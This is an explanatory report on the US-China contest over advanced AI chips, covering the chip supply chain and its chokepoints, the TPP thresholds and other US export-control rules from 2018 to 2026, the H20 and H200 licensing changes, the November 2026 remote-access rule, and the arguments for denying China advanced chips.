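# The US-China contest over advanced chips and the export controls that divide them

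## How advanced chips are made and how their export is controlled

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines and software used to make them. It has controlled AI chips as a class since October 2022, and two administrations have tightened, loosened and rewritten the controls. China has responded by building up its own chip industry and by restricting exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers need. Chinese companies have also bought or rented American chips through other countries, sometimes unlawfully. Both sides want compute, the computing power available for AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a dataset from a research group that follows computing trends, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

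Export controls have force in this market because production depends on a few companies, in a few countries, that nobody can easily replace.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many simple calculations at once, as AI models require. The first stage of making one is design, which American companies lead. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips, as does the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company Huawei, whose Ascend series is China's leading line. Competitors can design rival chips, but they cannot quickly copy the software around Nvidia's. Programmers work with Nvidia chips through a platform called CUDA, and Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is far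 less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, where they can get them, for at least a few years.

Most chip designers own no factories. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Epoch AI estimates does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds transistors layer by layer on a silicon disc, and workers later cut the disc into rectangles called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. The work approaches the scale of single atoms, and TSMC's customers have found it easier to pay for its know-how than to reproduce it. The company is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its plants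 are still in Taiwan.

China's leading fab company is SMIC. Its densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against roughly 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin generation, according to a September 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei. SMIC also has more trouble with defects. Defects are spread roughly evenly across the silicon, so a large die is more likely to contain one, and the share of usable dies falls exponentially as the die grows. Huawei cut the logic dies of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, to about 400 square millimetres each, from about 665 in the previous model. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to get more working dies out of SMIC's process.

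Much of SMIC's difficulty comes from its lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Fabs use them to print the finest chip features. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns than one exposure allows. Each extra pass slows production, adds cost and creates another chance of error. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. Because ASML is Dutch, the US government needed cooperation from other governments. It negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their equipment controls with its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

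A fast logic die is of little use if it has to wait for data, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. HBM is a stack of memory dies, connected to the logic die by thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry. China's main hope is the memory company CXMT, but Chinese HBM is about two generations behind, and at the start of 2026 CXMT made too little of it for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. Epoch AI infers that Huawei uses slower but more plentiful memory in one version of the Ascend 950 to save its HBM for another version that needs the speed more.

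Packaging joins logic and memory dies into one unit. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so the most powerful chips combine several. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, which sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon full of copper wiring. TSMC's version of this technique, CoWoS, is the industry standard, so Taiwan controls much of this step too. Packaging is difficult because one bad connection can ruin a package full of good, expensive dies.

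Packaging and memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025 more than logic dies did. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI companies could get more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and other electronics, but there was hardly anyone left to outbid for packaging. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported in April that TSMC's 3-nanometre fabrication capacity had also become scarce, along with packaging equipment and materials. Omdia, a market research firm, expects shortages to last until at least 2027, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026). Any chip that goes to China therefore comes out of a supply that buyers elsewhere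 also want.

Manufacturers mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into servers, together with ordinary processors, storage and networking equipment. Nvidia's NVL72 system links 72 chips so they can work on one job together at high speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks, using more chips to partly offset the lower performance of each one. No country controls server assembly the way Taiwan controls fabrication. The main chokepoints on Epoch AI's list are TSMC, the HBM makers and ASML, which are all earlier in the supply chain.

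The servers go into a data centre, which must supply power and cooling. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State. Epoch AI puts component spending for the same four American designers at about $53 billion in 2025, which excludes the cost of networking, buildings, land and electricity. A data centre's owner can rent out its chips over the internet to users anywhere. A company in Beijing can train a model on servers in Malaysia without importing anything, a practice that US officials call remote access.

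### Why compute matters, and how to count it

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text, images or code through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. This takes thousands of chips running together for weeks. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute has come from using more chips, 33% from longer training and only 27% from better chips. A developer who cannot get the best chips can therefore make up part of the difference with more chips or longer training, though this takes more money and electricity.

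Running a trained model, known as inference, uses compute for every request. The chip first processes the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer piece by piece, repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory, and at this stage memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. A company with few chips can serve few customers, even if its model is good. Chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown.

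Chips differ so much in computing power that analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than units. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares chips by their peak speed in calculations with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. Amazon's Trainium2 reaches about two-thirds of the H100's speed, so three Trainium2 chips count as about two H100e. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no published 8-bit figure, so the researchers assume its 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, which makes a 910C equal to a little over three-quarters of an H100. Newer American chips equal several H100s each. For example, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026 and counts them as 23 million H100e.

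The H100e unit is based on a chip's specifications and doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or the quality of the software, so it can understate or overstate what chips do in practice. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown only 2.6-fold. Huawei's chips probably do less in practice than their H100e figure implies, because Huawei's CANN software uses the hardware less efficiently than Nvidia's CUDA does.

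### How an export control works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An earlier statute on dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, expired in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The 2018 Act has no expiry date. It gives the President power to control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. In the Act's statement of policy, which is part of the U.S. Code, Congress limited the use of controls to what is necessary for national security or foreign policy and required the government to keep assessing their effect on American technological leadership. Congress also acknowledged there that controls by one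 country alone generally work less well when buyers can easily find the same goods elsewhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed export rules. It keeps a list of controlled goods and technologies, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The standard BIS uses to review an application often decides the outcome. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence by default, which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice. Under case-by-case review, they consider each sale on its merits. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, provided that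 a laboratory in the United States tests the chips first.

Some controls apply to specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to send them controlled goods. The list's weakness is that it covers only the organisations it names. Huawei, which is on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese state consortium in November 2020 and reportedly transferred research teams to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which could then resume dealings with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

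The foreign direct product rule can extend American law to a chip that never enters the United States, such as one TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. Congress spelled out a version of the test in a 2024 law on Iran, now a note in the U.S. Code. A foreign-made item comes under US control if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology. Because advanced fabs everywhere depend on American equipment, the clause about plants covers most of the world's advanced chips. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020 by extending US control to chips that foreign firms made for it with American tools. The version for advanced AI chips now applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its rules in November 2026, according to a client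 note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Liability is harder to settle in cases of diversion, where a seller ships a chip to a permitted buyer and it ends up with a forbidden one. Much then depends on what the seller knew. The regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability", as quoted by a compliance blog at NYU, and officials may infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard of known facts. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to look for "red flags", meaning anything abnormal in a deal that suggests an improper user or destination.

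In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty over sales to a Chinese military university. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, says the BIS part of the settlement depended on what the company had reason to know, and puts the total at $140 million. The Congressional Research Service puts it at about $213 million. Under the same standard, a seller deceived by a customer's plausible papers may not be liable. The standard also applies to the remote-access rule of November 2026, which requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China.

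### What the two governments want

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said its revised chip controls were meant to slow China's military modernisation, advanced weapons development and surveillance without undercutting American technological leadership. US policy has also aimed to slow the growth of competing Chinese capabilities. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds a commercial aim, "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate purposes. US agencies now use "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". In 2014, before the chip controls, China's government declared its aim to build a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, and its policies call for technological self-reliance.

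Four positions have formed around these aims. Supporters of denial want to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, declared the best chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). *Protecting the Foundation*, Chris McGuire's testimony to Congress, called the controls one of the most powerful tools the United States has in its technological competition with China. Supporters of sales argue that American companies should compete for the Chinese market because the revenue keeps them ahead and the sales keep Chinese customers dependent on their products. The Chinese government holds that the country must be able to supply itself, and it answers foreign restrictions with its own. Advocates of restraint would limit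 controls to a smaller set of goods with clear military importance and have Washington and Beijing negotiate over the rest.

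## What the US rules forbid, and how they changed from 2018 to 2026

The US rules have changed nearly every year since 2018. As of early December 2026, BIS refuses by default to license exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but it reviews applications for the older H200 case by case. It also restricts the machines and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies need to make substitutes. Those companies can still rent American chips in other countries, but large rentals have required a licence since 19 November 2026. Several of these rules exist because a company found a lawful way around an earlier one.

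### From single companies to a class of chips

The US began by restricting sales to individual companies. In April 2018 BIS banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken the terms of a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its board.

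BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so American suppliers needed licences to sell to it. Huawei could still order chips from TSMC, because chips made in Taiwan to Huawei's designs were not American exports. In May 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to claim control over chips that Huawei had designed and that foreign fabs made with American tools. Huawei could still buy chips designed by others, so in August BIS extended the control to those too. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020.

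That left Huawei dependent on SMIC, which BIS listed in December 2020. BIS adopted a presumption of denial only for equipment used solely for the most advanced chips (10 nanometres and below) and reviewed other applications case by case. SMIC could therefore keep buying many deep ultraviolet machines, which it later used to make Huawei's AI chips. SMIC had also ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew the export licence after it expired in 2019, so ASML could not ship it.

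The Entity List still did not cover subsidiaries that BIS had not named. BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 by extending the list to affiliates of listed companies, but BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the change for a year.

On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from restricting particular companies to restricting the technology itself. It required a licence to send any sufficiently powerful AI chip to any buyer in China, and also controlled goods meant for Chinese supercomputers. BIS justified this by citing China's "military-civil fusion development strategy", a policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The same rule required a licence to supply American equipment, or the help of American citizens and residents, to Chinese fabs making advanced logic chips (16 or 14 nanometres and below), working memory (18 nanometres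 and below) or storage memory (128 or more layers). The restriction on people mattered because chipmaking machines need constant servicing, much of which American engineers did on site.

BIS published the rule without first inviting comments, and some later commenters objected. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts.

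### How BIS scores a chip

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100 met both. Nvidia cut the chip's link speed to 400 GB/s, kept its arithmetic speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the same change to the H100 and called that version the H800.

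In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. What remained was a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Manufacturers usually advertise the doubled figure, so the score is usually the advertised speed times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, but each operation counts for twice as much, so the score stays the same. If a chip's score varies with bit length, BIS uses the highest. It uses the speed for "dense" calculations and ignores the higher figures that manufacturers quote for calculations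 that skip zeros.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the top tier of control. This threshold alone would be easy to evade, because a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and the buyer could connect them. BIS therefore added a test of performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic dies. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also in the top tier if its density is at least 5.92. A second tier covers chips below these limits that have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send second-tier chips to China under an exception, after notifying BIS and giving it time to object.

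| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Tier under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Top |
| Nvidia H100, H800, H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Top |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 22 | Top |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | None |

Nvidia designed the H20 around these numbers. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is just under 3.2. The density is low because the H20's die is as large as the H100's but has most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

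Like the H100e unit, TPP does not measure memory. The H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the H100's speed but reads its memory faster, at 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China to dozens of countries that BIS associated with a risk of diversion or weapons proliferation, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would normally approve sales to these countries, but would normally refuse them if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The headquarters test applied worldwide, so a Chinese company could no longer buy the chips through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Exporters also had to put the chip's control classification on the invoice so that later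 buyers would know how it was classified.

One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the chip thresholds.

### Tools and memory

By late 2024 the chip rules were fairly strict as written, but Chinese companies could still buy many of the tools and components for making their own chips. To address this, on 2 December 2024 BIS created eight new control entries and revised eight more for chipmaking equipment, HBM and related software and technology, according to the law firm Covington's alert *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The new controls covered 24 kinds of equipment, including tools for etching silicon and depositing thin layers of material on it. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and fabs.

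For memory, BIS used another density measure, the bandwidth of a stack divided by its area. It set the threshold at 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. South Korean companies make most HBM, so the control would have had little effect without the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, Samsung and SK Hynix needed an American licence to sell HBM to China.

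The HBM control did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. The H20 carries 96 gigabytes of HBM, so Chinese companies could still get the memory by buying H20s.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) also extended US export controls to some foreign-made tools, including any that contained a chip made with American technology and were bound for certain listed fabs. BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with comparable controls.

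### The rest of the world, and the foundries

The Biden administration issued two more large rules in its last days, in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for top-tier chips almost everywhere. The United States and 18 close allies would have had largely free access, and arms-embargoed countries almost none. Every other country would have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and data-centre operators that met security standards could have received more. BIS also wanted to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers do not publish them. Affected companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of these requirements, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

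Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because on 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. American chip companies and several allied governments had objected to its quotas on friendly countries. BIS did not remove the rule from the regulations for another eighteen months. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts still applied, because the rule had also written some of BIS's older guidance into law.

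The second rule survived and applies to foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC had made dies for a Chinese design company, and those dies later turned up in Huawei's AI chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that any logic chip it makes at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a top-tier AI chip, and therefore needs a licence, unless there is evidence that it is not. The foundry can rely on a designer that BIS has approved or that qualifies as "authorized", a temporary status for designers in trusted countries. Otherwise the chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has about 80 billion), and the foundry or a trusted packaging company must vouch for the count.

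BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, because many needed more time. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the other ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. It wanted to oversee companies that might use a foundry in a third country to make chips they could not buy.

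### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the government told the company by letter that it would need one for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link speeds. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company this way without publishing a rule. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it began to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. The published thresholds stayed the same throughout, so neither the ban nor its reversal appeared in the regulations.

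BIS did change the regulations for the H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X is barely within them, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, and the B200 exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer cannot design a new chip to fit the limits, as Nvidia designed the H20 to fit earlier ones.

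This was a large step. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, the strongest Nvidia chip that had been available to China under the 2023 thresholds, and more than three times the TPP at which top-tier control begins. BIS left those thresholds in place, so the H200 still needs a licence. To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify several things:

- It has enough of the chip in the United States that sales to China will not delay any American order.
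- Production for China will not take foundry capacity away from equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of its shipments to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export.

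The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The application must also list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or owned by companies based there. Sales for military use remain forbidden.

The 50% limit is less strict than it may look, because it depends on how many H200s American customers have bought. For every two H200s shipped for use in the United States, one may go to China. If American customers switch to Blackwell and stop buying H200s, the limit on sales to China stops rising. The foundry condition doesn't mention HBM or packaging, which were the tighter bottlenecks in 2025, but a shortage of either might still break the first condition by delaying American orders.

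The new policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China have to pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25% of the revenue. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. As a result, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting an H200 in Beijing than for its subsidiary in Malaysia.

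By July 2026 the US government had cleared Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and then ZTE, which it had cut off in 2018, to buy Nvidia's H200 (Ferreira, 2026, *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*). Blackwell remained off limits, and Beijing still had to agree to the purchases.

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that again addressed Chinese-owned companies abroad. In July the administration made it easier to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries to which the 2023 rule had extended the controls.

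### Renting chips abroad

None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting the chips. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This meant that a foreign data centre could lawfully buy thousands of Nvidia chips and rent them all to one Chinese company. In May 2025 BIS warned that a licence might be needed if an exporter knew that the customer would train models for weapons or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training remained allowed.

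The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS still does not treat renting out access to chips as an export, but whether the chips themselves need an export licence now depends on who will use them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later rents a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company, even if it had no part in the original export.

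"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The export regulations, as republished by CustomsMobile, already told licence applicants to work out an aggregate TPP by adding up the scores of the individual chips. The threshold therefore works out as follows:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 H100s or H200s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 330 B200s

That is a small amount for a modern data centre. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer would reach the limit with its fifth rack. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which add up to about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the limit.

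According to Morrison Foerster, "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system, count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work over several connected buildings. Separate data centres count separately, so a Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s in each of several places. That would be of limited use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model, because each site can answer requests on its own. The threshold therefore probably limits training more than inference.

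BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters for companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose recommendation systems use a great deal of compute. It will be hard to police because the same chips can run recommender systems and train language models.

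BIS reviews applications under the data-centre control case by case. A Chinese company's overseas subsidiary faces a presumption of denial if it wants to buy Blackwell chips, but a data centre that wants to rent it the same chips does not. How far the rule restricts Chinese companies will depend on how many data-centre licences BIS grants.

The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore keep filling a data centre in Malaysia with chips without a licence, provided it does not rent too much of it to Chinese customers, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the chips. The Commerce Secretary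 can add more countries, and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. The rule also formally deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Data-centre operators that were already renting a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies present the hardest legal problem, because they may have bought their chips lawfully and rented them out under the position BIS had held since 2009. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS is relying mainly on its power to restrict an operator's next purchase of chips, which is a serious threat to any business that has to keep buying new ones. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legal status of past rentals "contestable" and advise companies to comment on the threshold and on how to add up linked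 sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

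## The case for keeping advanced chips from China

Three weeks before BIS issued the October 2022 rule, the White House set out the reasoning behind it. Supporters of denying China advanced chips believe that the country with the best AI will have a military and economic advantage, and that the United States can keep this advantage by withholding the hardware. Both American parties hold this view. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the opening statements at a hearing on 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive of putting national security at risk for profit.

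### As large a lead as possible

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the aim of the policy in a speech on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the government had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible."

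Under a sliding scale, the limit on sales rises as technology improves. China always gets chips that are a few years old, American companies keep the revenue, and the gap stays about the same. Under Sullivan's goal, the limit stays fixed and the gap grows every year. Gregory Allen, an AI policy researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, wrote in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (October 2022) that the Biden administration intended to hold its chip thresholds constant while the rest of the world advanced.

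Sullivan argued that computing was a "force multiplier" because advances in it speed up progress in many other fields. He also said that restrictions imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced its army to use dishwasher chips in its equipment. He concluded that export controls could go beyond preventing harmful sales and become "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries. The Russian example is weaker support than it seems because, as Allen pointed out, every major chip-producing country except China joined those restrictions, whereas the United States imposed the October 2022 controls alone.

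This policy became known as "the Sullivan doctrine", according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). Sullivan himself calls his method "small yard, high fence", which means tightly controlling a small number of technologies.

### From chips to security

The whole argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI brings military and economic power.
2. Compute limits how good a country's AI can be and how widely it can use it.
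3. The United States and its allies control the supply of compute.
4. China cannot replace that supply soon.
5. Denial therefore gives the United States a lead, and the lead buys security, or time to make AI safe.

Allen relies most on the military part of the first step because it explains why the ban covers civilian buyers. He argues that under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the armed forces can always get the best commercial technology. In 2015 the Obama administration tried a narrower ban, which stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology and other military supercomputer centres. Shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university used them to build world-leading supercomputers. Allen concludes that the only realistic way to keep chips from the Chinese military is to stop selling them to anyone in China.

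David Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute who worked on technology at the National Security Council, gave the Senate more recent examples in *AI and the American Dream*. He cited Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in a single night in 2025, but did not say how much AI contributed to them or whether they required much compute. He also warned that AI lets governments track and coerce people individually.

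The step about compute is the main one for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and competes with Chinese developers. His January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, disputes the view that chips matter less than Washington believed, which many people had adopted after DeepSeek came close to American models at a lower cost. In its invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If someone then finds a way to train twice as efficiently, the 40% model costs only $5 million. But Amodei argues that better models are so valuable that companies will spend as much as before, or more, to train a better one. Efficiency therefore helps whoever has the most chips, as long as everyone learns the same techniques.

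Amodei also disputed that DeepSeek had few chips. It reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, and he guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many. DeepSeek used a small part of its stock for the final training run of V3, but companies also need chips for experiments. Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on Chinese technology, that whether DeepSeek kept up would depend on how many chips it could get.

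Some Chinese researchers agree that compute is holding them back. At a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said there was at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the compute gap. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, said the gap "might even be widening". Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, quoted both in testimony to Congress published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). These admissions are useful evidence, although researchers who are behind have some reason to blame their equipment.

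Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, focuses on who controls the supply of chipmaking tools and whether China can replace them. In November 2025 he testified that five companies had 80–85% of the world market for these tools. Three are American, one is Dutch and one is Japanese, and the Dutch and Japanese companies' advanced tools contain parts that only American firms make. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market and 14% of the Chinese market. McGuire thinks a fab with only Chinese equipment probably couldn't make anything more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, a technology from 2004.

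McGuire attributes the delay to the difficulty of building the machines. An EUV machine fires a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors then direct the light onto the silicon. If a mirror were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be less than two centimetres high. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. ASML's chief executive has said that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's best machines. But McGuire's market figures are three years old, and by his own account the Chinese toolmakers' share had more than doubled since 2020.

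Chinese chipmakers can make AI chips with the foreign tools they have, but not many. Moolenaar (2026), in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, told the House Select Committee on China in April that Huawei's planned 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips amounted to less than a week of American production, adjusted for quality. This is plausible. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia alone is 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, or about 440,000 a week, so Moolenaar is right if a 950PR has less than about 59% of an H100's computing power.

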